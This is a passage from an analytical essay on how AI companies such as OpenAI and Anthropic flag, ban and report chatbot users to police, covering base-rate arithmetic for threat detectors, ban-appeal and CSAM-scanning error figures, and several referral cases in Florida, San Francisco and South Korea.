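But a low overall error rate doesn't help a user who is wrongly banned. If OpenAI cut its wrongful bans from 2% to 1%, a regulator would rightly be pleased, but Ruth's account could still be closed. The *Mathews* test has the same limitation. The Court wrote that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", which is sensible for deciding what to offer everyone, but the exceptions still have to be corrected one at a time.

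An error at OpenAI in July 2026 needed both kinds of remedy. The company suspended a large number of accounts by mistake on July 5 and later reported that it had resolved the problem for all of them. This general fix was much faster than handling each appeal separately. Yet one user reported in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that he was still locked out, possibly because the company had processed his appeal before it rolled out the fix. He was told that he probably needed an individual review.

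Appeals are also one of the best sources of evidence for an overseer. The largest platforms that reported outcomes reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they ruled on in late 2025, according to Maynard's analysis of their EU filings on a personal blog. A regulator can use a figure like that to decide where to start looking. But this evidence is easily lost when platforms don't report outcomes, as in the same filings, where Google Search recorded 17.8 million complaints without disclosing how any of them ended.

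A company could therefore keep ban appeals cheap and quick and put most of its effort into finding the causes of repeated errors. Referrals are few enough that an outside examiner could read them all, along with a sample of the cases that reviewers considered and dropped. But Ruth would have no more say over this stranger reading her conversation than she had over the others.

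## How often flags are wrong

Most reported users may never have planned to hurt anyone, even if the detector is accurate and the reviewers are careful. Very few people plan violence, so even a tiny error rate among everyone else can produce far more false flags than true ones.

### Why rare dangers produce false flags

In this invented example, a provider has one billion users, and 1,000 of them are planning violence. Its detector catches 95% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which makes 950 true flags and about 1,000,000 false ones. Reviewers then read all the flagged conversations and keep 80% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, leaving 760 real cases and about 10,000 mistakes. The precision after review, meaning the share of remaining flags that are correct, is about 7%.

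The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the thing looked for is among everyone scanned. Here it is one in a million. Each stage of checking multiplies the odds that a flagged person is dangerous:

odds after review = base rate odds × (share of planners flagged ÷ share of others flagged) × (share of true flags kept ÷ share of false flags kept)

The detector multiplies the odds that a flag is right by 950, and the reviewers multiply them by another 80, for a combined factor of 76,000. Because the odds start at a million to one against, a flag that passes both is still more likely to be wrong than right. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

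| Change | Planners left after review | Harmless people left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 10,000 | 7% |
| The detector catches every planner | 800 | 10,000 | 7% |
| Reviewers keep every true flag | 950 | 10,000 | 9% |
| The detector wrongly flags 0.01% of others | 760 | 1,000 | 43% |
| Reviewers keep 0.1% of false flags | 760 | 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 users are planning violence | 7,600 | 10,000 | 43% |
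| 100 users are planning violence | 76 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many harmless people the detector wrongly flags and on the base rate, but barely on how many people planning violence it catches. A company can't control how many of its users plan violence, but it can choose to look for distress, which is far more common. A detector for distress would be right more often, and when it was wrong, an offer of help would do less damage than a police visit.

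The system in the example also misses 240 of the 1,000 planners. The detector doesn't flag 50, and reviewers dismiss the other 190 after reading what they wrote, as OpenAI's reviewers did in the Tumbler Ridge case. Telling reviewers to be more careful to avoid false flags would probably lead them to dismiss more planners.

The assumption that reviewers can dismiss 99% of false flags is generous, because the harmless messages that reach them are the ones that look most like threats, as Ruth's did. It is also generous to assume that reviewers would catch the real threats. They would read more than 1,000 harmless conversations for each real one, and after dismissing that many, they may dismiss the next without much thought.

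The other assumption is that the detector judges each user once, but real systems score messages or conversations. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 63% of people who wrote 1,000 harmless messages. In practice the mistakes would cluster, because a crime novelist would trigger the detector repeatedly and most people never would. Even so, an advertised false positive rate of 0.1% means little unless the company says whether it applies to users, conversations or messages.

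OpenAI counted just over 200 referrals in a quarter, far fewer than 10,760, so its process probably discards more cases than these hypothetical reviewers do. Most of those referrals could still be mistakes.

### Anthropic's overturned bans

Anthropic publishes the most useful figures on bans. By its own count, it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 decisions. These figures can be compared with earlier counts, including the one in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

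| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.4% |

Neither percentage in the last row, 10.6% or 0.4%, is an error rate, because only about one banned account in 29 led to an appeal and nobody knows how many of the others had a good case. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, there would be 42,000 wrongful bans. If the people who didn't appeal had been wronged as often as those who did, there would be about 1.2 million. The true number could be higher if many people with good cases gave up, or if Anthropic wrongly rejected many appeals. Anthropic may also have restored some accounts out of leniency, without thinking the ban was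 a mistake.

The totals also combine bans made for different reasons. In 2024 Anthropic described them as enforcement of its usage policy, which covers what people do with Claude. By January 2026 it had added violations of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Someone banned for appearing to be in an unsupported country may be able to win an appeal by proving where they live, but that isn't evidence about the threat classifier's accuracy. A spammer with 5,000 accounts may never appeal, which lowers the share of bans that are overturned.

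In 2026, bans rose nearly eightfold from the previous half-year, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Users appealed at almost the same rate in all three periods, so a greater willingness to appeal can't explain the difference. A faulty detector could have caused a burst of wrongful bans, more bans could have rested on grounds that are easy to disprove, such as a user's location, or the people deciding appeals could have become more lenient. Anthropic could help outsiders choose between these explanations by publishing the number of bans, appeals and overturns for each ground.

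To measure its actual error rate, an AI company would need to have people who took no part in the original decisions review a random sample of bans. If they judged 50 out of 1,000 content bans to be wrong, the error rate would be about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. This estimate would cover users who never appealed, though it would still depend on the reviewers' judgment.

### Error rates that measure different things

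Companies that scan for CSAM have published more about their mistakes, partly because a temporary EU law allowed email and messaging services to scan voluntarily only if they reported their errors each year. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects the results, but the error rates aren't directly comparable because companies calculated them differently.

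| Company | Reported error rate, 2024 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | Files flagged by hash-matching that reviewers did not confirm (10 of 1,834) |
| Meta | 0.12% | Files restored and account actions reversed, out of about 1.5 million files acted on |
| Yubo | 13% | Automated flags for grooming on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% | Successful appeals, out of none counted |
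| Microsoft | None | Too little data to calculate a rate |

Google's figure is the closest to what a flagged user would want to know. When its system matched a file to a known image, reviewers agreed more than 99% of the time. Meta's figure has the same weakness as Anthropic's 0.4%, because it counts only mistakes that were reversed. Meta reversed 1,800 of the about 76,900 decisions that users appealed, so it could have reported an error rate of 2.3% from the same data.

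Yubo, a social app for young people, had the highest error rate, at 13%, down from 20% the year before. But it was searching for grooming, in which an adult manipulates a child for sexual purposes, so its moderators had to interpret conversations. Its rate may therefore be a better guide than Google's much smaller one to what happens when software reads chats.

Tests of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hash-matching tool, led to an estimate of no more than one false match in 50 billion. That estimate measures how often a harmless image matches by accident, while Google's 10 mistakes in 1,834 were flags that reviewers rejected, so the two figures don't conflict. A tool can also correctly match a file to an image that should never have been on the list.

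The European Commission also confuses precision with the false positive rate. It writes that a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, can be set to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of flagged images that show abuse, whereas the false positive rate is the share of harmless images that are flagged. Both figures could be correct only if roughly one in ten of the scanned images showed abuse. Microsoft identified about 26,000 abusive items among the 9.6 billion it scanned worldwide in 2024, or about one in 370,000. If a tool with a 0.1% false positive rate scanned the same items, it would wrongly flag about 9.6 million of them, and fewer than 0.3% of its flags would be right.

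Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning of private messages, objects in his *Chat control evaluation report* to making the EU law permanent when the European Commission admits that it has too little data to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. He also points to "significant error rates". The Commission concluded that reviewers overwhelmingly confirm flagged material and that nothing indicated the law was disproportionate. Google's results for known images support the Commission, while Yubo's results for conversations support Breyer. Breyer is more convincing on proportionality, because companies count errors in different ways or not at all, so their data would contain little evidence of disproportion even if it existed.

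### OpenAI's image classifier

Companies look for new abusive images with classifiers, which estimate whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse. OpenAI released one in November 2026 that is free to vetted organizations. In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

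To find the same number of abusive images, the new tool would flag 520 images where the old one might have flagged 1,000, which is a large improvement for people whose pictures are innocent. OpenAI also reported that the new tool's flags were about twice as likely to be right, but this is the same result in another form, because 1,000 divided by 520 is 1.9. This ratio alone doesn't establish how often the flags are right. The share of correct flags could have risen from 2% to 4%, or from 40% to nearly 80%.

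Three companies that tested the classifier early gave more concrete figures, each measuring something else:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse images. This is precision, but only for the images the classifier was surest about.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The other three could include false flags, but also cases in which a warning seemed enough or the evidence was too thin.
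- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. This is recall, the share of real cases caught, and is compatible with any number of false flags.

Reports that the classifier was "72% accurate" at one company and "90% accurate" at another don't show that it worked better at the second.

OpenAI also published test results by race, age and sex in a model card, a document that describes how a model was trained and how well it works. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are representative, the tool is more likely to miss the abuse of Black children. The results don't show that Black users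 face more false accusations, because they measure missed cases.

Rodriguez and colleagues expect OpenAI to find the cause of the gap, and they praise the company for disclosing it, since rival classifiers could have larger gaps and their developers publish no such cards. The racial labels are crude because American racial categories don't correspond neatly to how people look. The training data came from outside organizations, and a classifier trained on the British police's image database might have different weaknesses.

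According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, teams without this kind of detail choose the wrong cutoffs and send human reviewers to the wrong cases. A company that knew about the gap could have people check more of the images that the classifier scored just below its cutoff.

### What the police make of the reports

Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. It attributes 12,614 to hash-matching, 2,018 to a classifier for new images and 193 to other concerns such as grooming or trafficking, which leaves 254 unexplained. About 85% of the itemized reports therefore concern files that matched a known image, and such a match is strong evidence. The breakdown does not show how many reports in any category were mistaken. The total can't be compared with the 5,005 that Anthropic gave for the previous half-year, because that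 figure counted pieces of content and one report can contain several.

In 2024, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 reports from NCMEC, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law, according to *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025), a press release from the interior ministry, the BKA and the government's abuse commissioner. The other 48% were not. In 2023, about 50% were not relevant, based on the 89,336 relevant reports given in a paper of the German parliament (Bundestag, 2025) and the total that Germany gave the Commission.

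The German total doesn't separate false positives from other reports, so it doesn't show that half of all reports accuse innocent people. An image may be legal in Germany even though American law required a company to report it, or a report may contain too little information to establish a crime. The clear false positives are cases where the person in the picture is an adult, or where a parent photographed a child at the beach.

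The numbers fall further at later stages. heise online's *Sexual abuse* quotes the BKA's president, Holger Münch, as saying that the office forwarded cases to state authorities 16,000 times as a result of the 2024 reports. That is about 8% of the number of reports, a figure that would badly understate their precision if officers combined several reports about one person into a single case. Sweden told the European Commission that it combines reports this way, and that some reports don't describe crimes under Swedish law. Denmark opened 2,097 cases in 2024 after receiving 10,918 reports.

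Convictions would be a stricter test. In September 2026, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026), in *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*, asked the German government how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to an investigation, a search, a charge or a conviction. The question comes from members of the AfD, a far-right opposition party, but it is the right one for finding out how reports turn out. Convictions would still undercount real cases, because police often can't identify the person behind an account. Münch said 75% of leads currently produced a suspect.

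The number of reports matters as well as the share that are wrong. According to heise online, BKA officers are already overwhelmed by reports. The EU law on voluntary scanning has since lapsed, but *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) found that the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month in June 2026. Officers who spend time on reports that involve no crime have less time for children in danger.

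The German figures suggest that a legal duty to report threats could lead providers to report too much. A provider can be fined under American law for knowingly failing to report CSAM, so it has good reason to send in an image it is unsure about. German police then find that about half of what they receive isn't a criminal matter. Threats would likely be harder to assess than images, which an officer can check by looking at them.

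### Why threats are harder to recognize

An abuse image is itself evidence of a crime, but Ruth's message is only evidence that she might commit one later, and no one can confirm that she will by reading it more carefully. Detecting grooming is a closer comparison because it requires inferring an adult's intentions from text. A 2025 review of earlier research, cited by the European Commission, found that machine learning could detect grooming with 92% accuracy.

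Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, can be misleading when a detector looks for something rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves grooming. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. A detector that correctly classified 92% of the grooming conversations and 92% of the rest would be 92% accurate, but only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

Yubo reports that moderators confirmed 87% of its grooming flags, a figure it calls accuracy but which is actually precision. The figure may be so much higher than 1% because grooming is more common on an app full of teenagers, because Yubo uses a high cutoff, or because moderators tend to agree with the software. A chatbot company searching for planned attacks is looking for something much rarer. Schools also use software that flags violent language, and officials in Lawrence, Kansas, dismissed almost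 two-thirds of the alerts as nonissues.

Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Rodriguez and colleagues note that researchers have documented demographic disparities in text moderation for years. One study they link to, by Maarten Sap and others in 2019, found that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets by Black Americans as offensive. The people who labeled the training data had misjudged the dialect, and they did so less often when the researchers told them which dialect they were reading. The study tested older models on offensive language on Twitter, so the twofold difference may not apply to threats in chats. But the cause could easily recur, because people still label the examples that threat classifiers learn from.

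In the invented example, doubling the false positive rate for a tenth of the users would raise the number of false flags in that group from 100,000 to 200,000. If reviewers dismissed false flags at the usual rate, precision for that group would fall from about 7% to under 4%, and it would fall further if reviewers misjudged the same dialect. Overall figures would hardly change, so the provider would not notice the problem unless it measured that group separately.

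Language raises the same concern. OpenAI has released models that judge text against a written policy, which a provider could use to check Ruth's message. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* includes an initial test in several languages, but it covers chat, which is not the models' intended use. A model can answer questions well in Turkish and still mistake a Turkish insult for a death threat. A provider would have to test the flags themselves in each language to find out whether the model makes such mistakes.

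Mental illness can also make flags hard to judge. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of hurting someone they love, and these thoughts horrify them. They may describe the thoughts to a chatbot at length and repeatedly ask whether they are a danger to others. A detector that looks for violent content, a named person and a pattern over time would find all three. A reviewer with clinical training might recognize the disorder, but others might read the messages as a confession. Messages from someone with paranoid delusions could be harder to judge, because the same sentence might express fear or a plan to attack first.

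A provider could measure false flags in such groups fairly well because harmless conversations are plentiful, but measuring missed attackers is much harder. Suppose a company had conversations from five users who later attacked someone, and its detector had flagged four of them. The company would estimate that the detector catches 80% of attackers, with a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 99%. A company would therefore have the most trouble checking the 95% detection rate in the invented example.

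## What being flagged does to people

If Ruth is flagged by mistake, she might only get an unhelpful reply, or armed officers might come to her door. Far more people probably experience the mild consequences, but the severe ones are much harder to undo.

### Refused and downgraded answers

The mildest consequence of being flagged is a refusal. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested filters that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical and similar weapons. In a sample of real traffic, the filters raised the share of conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance. If the estimate is right, the filters would block about one extra conversation in 260. Most people would hardly notice, but a scientist who studies toxins could run into the filters every day.

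A provider can also answer flagged requests with a weaker model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, it sent requests that looked like risky hacking to an older model. It warned that this could affect legitimate security work, and let professionals verify their identity to regain access. Legitimate work is easy to flag by mistake because someone testing an employer's network asks many of the same questions as someone breaking into it. A downgrade can do more harm than a refusal if the user doesn't notice it, since a researcher who gets a poor answer may conclude that a program has no flaw. A wrongly flagged researcher also has to prove their identity to correct the company's error, and a student without an employer may have trouble qualifying.

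The timing of a refusal would matter most to Ruth. If ChatGPT stopped answering after her threat, it would also refuse to help with the letter of complaint she asked for next, which was a peaceful way to deal with her anger.

### Losing an account

A banned user can lose years of saved conversations, the files and custom tools in the account, and perhaps the rest of a subscription. A small business that has built its product on the model may have to stop serving its own customers. Even a mistaken ban that the company later reverses can have these effects while it lasts, as OpenAI's mass suspension of July 2026 did.

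The best-documented false positive of this kind involved photographs rather than a chatbot. Kashmir Hill reported it in the New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022). In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone had copied the pictures to Google's servers, and Google disabled his account two days after he took them.

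He lost his email, his contacts and the photographs of his son's first years. He also used Google's phone service, so he lost his number and couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts. He appealed, explaining the infection, and Google turned him down.

Google had also reported him. San Francisco police obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages and files, and the detective concluded that no crime had occurred. But the detective couldn't reach the father, whose phone number and email address no longer worked. He learned of the investigation from a letter that came in December, about ten months after he took the pictures. He sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account. A lawsuit would have cost about $7,000, and he decided not to sue. Hill found a second father, in Houston, whom the police had also cleared and whose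 account Google also kept closed.

Human review did not prevent the mistake. Google told Hill that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the pictures, and that they had also found a video in the account that they considered a problem, which showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. The reviewers did not have the nurse's request for the photographs. Chatbots now accept pictures, and providers scan them for CSAM, so if a parent asks a chatbot about a child's rash, the provider could likewise describe the picture accurately and draw the wrong conclusion.

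Reversing bans too readily is also dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman who says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. According to her complaint, safety staff reviewed the account the next day, including a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". She alleges that the company failed to suspend his access or warn the people he had named. If she is right, the reviewers misjudged a correct flag.

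### The San Francisco referral

The man who threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in August 2026 had also told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle. Anthropic told the San Francisco police that he intended to kill its employees, and it banned his account. He told The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking. He had not been arrested or charged when the Standard published its report on September 4, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*.

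The police had to judge the threat without reading it because Anthropic, citing an internal policy, refused to show them the messages, according to the reporter Daniel Boguslaw's account of the Standard's article. Boguslaw criticizes the company for reporting a man for his speech and then withholding the evidence. The refusal kept the rest of the conversation private. But if the man was joking, his exact words were the best evidence of it, and officers who had only the company's summary could not check them for sarcasm. Sharing a short excerpt with the threat and the messages around it would have protected him better than sharing the whole conversation or none of it.

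None of this makes the referral a mistake. The man had named a victim and said he had a weapon, so the case would probably fit even the narrow exception Cheon and colleagues propose. The company also had reason to be nervous. Days after the messages, security guards reportedly stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed.

The case involves a conflict of interest that most referrals don't, because the company that decided whether the threat was credible was also its target. Anthropic's staff might take a threat against their own colleagues more seriously than the same words about a stranger. It would help if someone outside the company checked such referrals, even if only afterward.

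### A police visit in South Korea

Anthropic was again the target on the afternoon of November 24, 2026, when a man in his 40s in Namyangju, near Seoul, got angry with Claude's answers. He wrote that he would go to the company's headquarters and blow it up, shipping the explosives as cargo. Anthropic gave the message and his user information to the FBI, which asked the South Korean police for help. The police traced him through his internet address, according to *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026).

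Police went to a South Korean man's apartment at about 11 a.m. on December 2 over a threat he had made to the Claude chatbot, while a tactical unit stood by. He said he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke. The police found no explosives, decided he posed no danger and closed the case on the spot. They told the news agency AFP that the threat had apparently been a joke, as New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports.

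This case looks more like a false positive than any other in which an AI company is known to have reported a user. Anthropic's system correctly detected a threat, but the police found nobody about to carry it out. They visited the man, who was on the other side of the Pacific, eight days after he sent the message. They had time to learn something about him first, and a phone call or a visit from two officers might have been enough. But police who have read the word "explosives" in an FBI request have little reason to risk a smaller response.

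Nobody was hurt during the visit, and he kept his freedom. But because he had insulted a piece of software, he had to persuade police in his own home that he was not a bomber.

### Welfare checks and forced treatment

A police visit to help someone who has written about suicide is called a welfare check. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, but other systems lead to such visits. Facebook, which scans posts for signs of suicide, said in 2018 that it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide. That count does not show how many were in danger, welcomed the visit, or were hospitalized against their will.

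Marks (2019), cited by Cheon and colleagues, warned that automated detection of suicide risk on social media could lead to confrontations with police and unnecessary involuntary hospitalization. Deaths are rare, but The Washington Post counted at least 178 cases between 2019 and 2021 in which American police shot and killed a person whom someone had called them to help. Nobody knows how many such calls there were, so the risk per visit can't be calculated from this figure. Many of those calls also came from relatives who could see the person, whereas a chatbot company knows only what the person typed.

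Better evidence exists on forced treatment. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom doctors had evaluated for involuntary hospitalization. Doctors hospitalize the people who seem sickest, so simply comparing them with the people sent home would be misleading. But some doctors hospitalize more readily than others, and which doctor a patient gets is close to chance. The study used those differences to estimate the effect of hospitalization on patients whom some doctors would have hospitalized and others would have sent home. For this group, hospitalization roughly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months, and also the chance of a violent crime charge. Disruption to housing and work may explain part of the harm.

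The result does not apply to people whom every doctor would hospitalize, and they may benefit a great deal from hospitalization. It also comes from one county, where patients reached an evaluation by many routes, but none through a chatbot. Still, automated alerts are likely to bring in more people whom doctors would disagree about hospitalizing, because the alerts flag users whom no relative or doctor had thought sick enough to report. A company that sends police to every user who mentions suicide could therefore harm some of the people it wants to save. The trusted contact that OpenAI offers adults avoids much of this risk, since a friend can't commit anyone to a hospital.

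### The Florida arrest

The woman in Florida told Claude at 5:10 a.m. on Saturday, September 26, that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's" office. At 1:07 the next morning she wrote that this was the "last chance", that she was done, and that she had gotten a new gun that day. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, gives the times and wording from coverage of the arrest report.

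Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed the arrest report's account of how its staff came to read the messages and report her. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and an intelligence detective from the sheriff's office she had allegedly threatened took over the case.

She told investigators that she used AI like a "diary", according to Sheriff Carmine Marceno. He concluded that users "are never truly anonymous", a remark Constantin used in the title of *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026). Court records list a felony charge filed on September 30, four days after the first message. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing where a defendant answers the charge, for November 2. The offense carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

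She may have been venting or may have meant what she wrote. Calling a chatbot a diary explains why someone would write there, but not whether the entry was true, since people also record real plans in diaries. The published accounts don't establish whether she owned a gun. Still, a reviewer who saw a named target, a claim to have a new weapon and the words "last chance" within a day had good reason to worry, so the referral could be justified even if the prosecution fails.

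Instead of arresting her, the police could have visited her, asked about the gun and arranged for someone to see her again. An arrest keeps a dangerous person away from a target for a while, which a visit does not. But it also jails people who were only venting, and they can lose their jobs over a felony charge long before any trial.

*Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (Downing, 2026) counts this as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. That count is hard to put in context. According to the same article, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), Anthropic's report on government requests lists no emergency requests from the police in the second half of 2025, but it leaves out referrals the company makes itself.

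### Can a message to a machine be a threat?

Prosecutors charged the Florida woman under Florida Statute 836.10, which covers written threats to kill or injure someone, or to carry out a mass shooting or act of terrorism. The writer must send, post or transmit the threat in a way that another person may view it, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). She sent her words to software, so her case may depend on what "may view" means.

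The prosecution can point out that somebody did view them. Anthropic tells users that it monitors conversations and may share them with the police, so she could have known that a person might read hers. The statute also requires only that another person may see the message, whether or not the writer wants a reader.

The defense can reply that this reading is far too broad. Employees of a cloud storage company may be able to open a customer's files, so a private journal saved online would count as a transmitted threat. The history of the law also suggests a narrower purpose. In 2016 a Florida appeals court threw out a case against a student who had tweeted about a school shooting, because he had not sent the tweets to the people he threatened. In 2018 the legislature closed that gap by rewriting the law to cover threats that other people could see. Public posts frighten people because an audience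 reads them. The woman's messages, by contrast, would not have reached the sheriff's office if Anthropic had not passed them on.

The Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that the Constitution also requires prosecutors to prove the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Someone who believes that only a machine will read their messages may not have thought about how other people would react. A user who had read the company's privacy policy, or had received an earlier warning about violent messages, would find it harder to argue this, so publishing a monitoring policy could help prosecutors convict users who knew about it.

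The closest precedent is a federal case, *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997), in which an appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against a man who had exchanged violent fantasies with another man by email. The court reasoned that a message is a threat only if a reasonable person would see it as an attempt to achieve something through intimidation. Nobody can be intimidated by a message they never receive. Ruth would have an even better argument than the defendant, because she sent her threat only to a chatbot, while he wrote to another person. However, the decision interpreted a federal statute and doesn't bind Florida's courts, and one of the three judges dissented.

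In other cases the question hardly matters, because the user has done more than write to a chatbot. OpenAI reported another Florida man to the FBI after its system detected detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). The Daily Wire reports that he had also sent her sexually explicit texts from a series of numbers after she blocked him, and the charges included aggravated stalking. A deputy judged that his chats showed rehearsal and planning, but the logs contained only his side of the conversation, so the deputy could not see whether ChatGPT had encouraged or discouraged him.

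Police can make arrests before an appeals court settles the question, so even a defendant who eventually wins on the law has already been arrested. In the same Florida county, police had used a state threats law to arrest at least two dozen children since the start of 2020, according to WINK News' *Felony or free speech* (2022). One boy says police took him away in handcuffs at the end of fifth grade and he faced a felony charge for texting a joke to a friend.

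### Records that outlast the case

Records about a user can remain in several places after the user is cleared. Anthropic may keep the classifier's score for up to seven years, and the police have their own file. In the South Korean case, local officers closed the matter in a morning, but the FBI also received the man's message and details. The local officers' decision doesn't remove him from American records, and an old report about a bomb threat could cause trouble if he ever applied for a visa.

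Anthropic's corporate security staff also keep records. The company told The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that it tracks concerning behavior through a "person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. According to the Journal, security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents that the company reported to police. Boguslaw calls this "pre-crime" and ties it to the monitoring of activists. That label is loaded, and companies whose executives receive death threats commonly keep such lists. But a person on the list has no obvious way to learn about it, dispute it or get off it. It isn't public whether a joke to Claude is enough to put someone on it.

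News coverage may last longest. Several outlets published the Florida woman's full name within days of her arrest, and one also printed the name of her street. If prosecutors drop the charge, she may be able to have the court record expunged, but that won't remove the articles. An employer who searches for her in ten years will probably find reports of the arrest before learning how the case ended.

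### Do people confide less?

Monitoring could also affect people who are never flagged, if they stop writing about things that might look bad. Two well-known studies examined what happened after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about US government surveillance.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. After the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance, views fell by between 20% and 30%, depending on the calculation, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same drop.

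Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tracked Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries and had people rate how much trouble each term might cause a searcher. Searches for the terms most likely to interest the American government fell by roughly 2%. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms declined too.

The two studies found effects in the same direction but of different sizes, which is a reason not to reuse either number. Some of the decline may also reflect fading interest in terrorism after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. Penney's comparison articles make that explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

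Government surveillance is an imperfect guide to how people react to chatbot monitoring. The Snowden documents described secret monitoring by a state that can imprison people, while a chatbot company mostly refuses requests and closes accounts, which should make people less afraid. But chatbot users have more to hide, because describing a wish to hurt someone reveals much more about a person than looking up car bombs on Wikipedia. Someone who confides in a chatbot may also have nobody else to tell, whereas Wikipedia readers could find the same facts elsewhere.

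*It's Only a Computer* (Lucas and colleagues, 2014) comes closer. Participants talked about themselves to a virtual interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some of them that a computer ran it and others that a person controlled it. Those who believed the interviewer was only a computer were less afraid to disclose things and showed more sadness. If people open up because they think no human is there, learning about human review should make them more guarded. The experiment did not involve police or any penalty, so it may understate the effect of a story like the one from Florida.

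Surveys suggest that many people confide in chatbots despite their doubts. Tran and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for email. They also doubted that their chats would stay private, yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT. Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who had used general chatbots for mental health support, some of whom wrongly believed health privacy law protected what they wrote. People can't censor themselves in response to monitoring they don't know about, so these habits could change as more arrests make the news.

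The people who go silent may be the ones reporting is supposed to help. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists, and 70% said they feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalization. A chatbot user with the same fear can close the window, and the company will never know what they would have written.

No published study has measured whether chatbot users confide less after learning that a company reported someone. AI companies could check this with data they already have by comparing how often users in Florida and elsewhere mentioned violent or suicidal thoughts before and after the arrest. A decline might mean that fewer people had such thoughts, but that would be an unlikely explanation for a sharp drop that came in the week of the news and only where it was heavily covered.

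## Whether reporting prevents violence

A police visit to a harmless person is easier to defend if other referrals stop killings. A referral can stop a killing only if the user would otherwise attack someone and the report reaches the right officers in time. The officers must then identify the user and have a lawful, effective way to intervene, such as removing a gun or getting the person into treatment.

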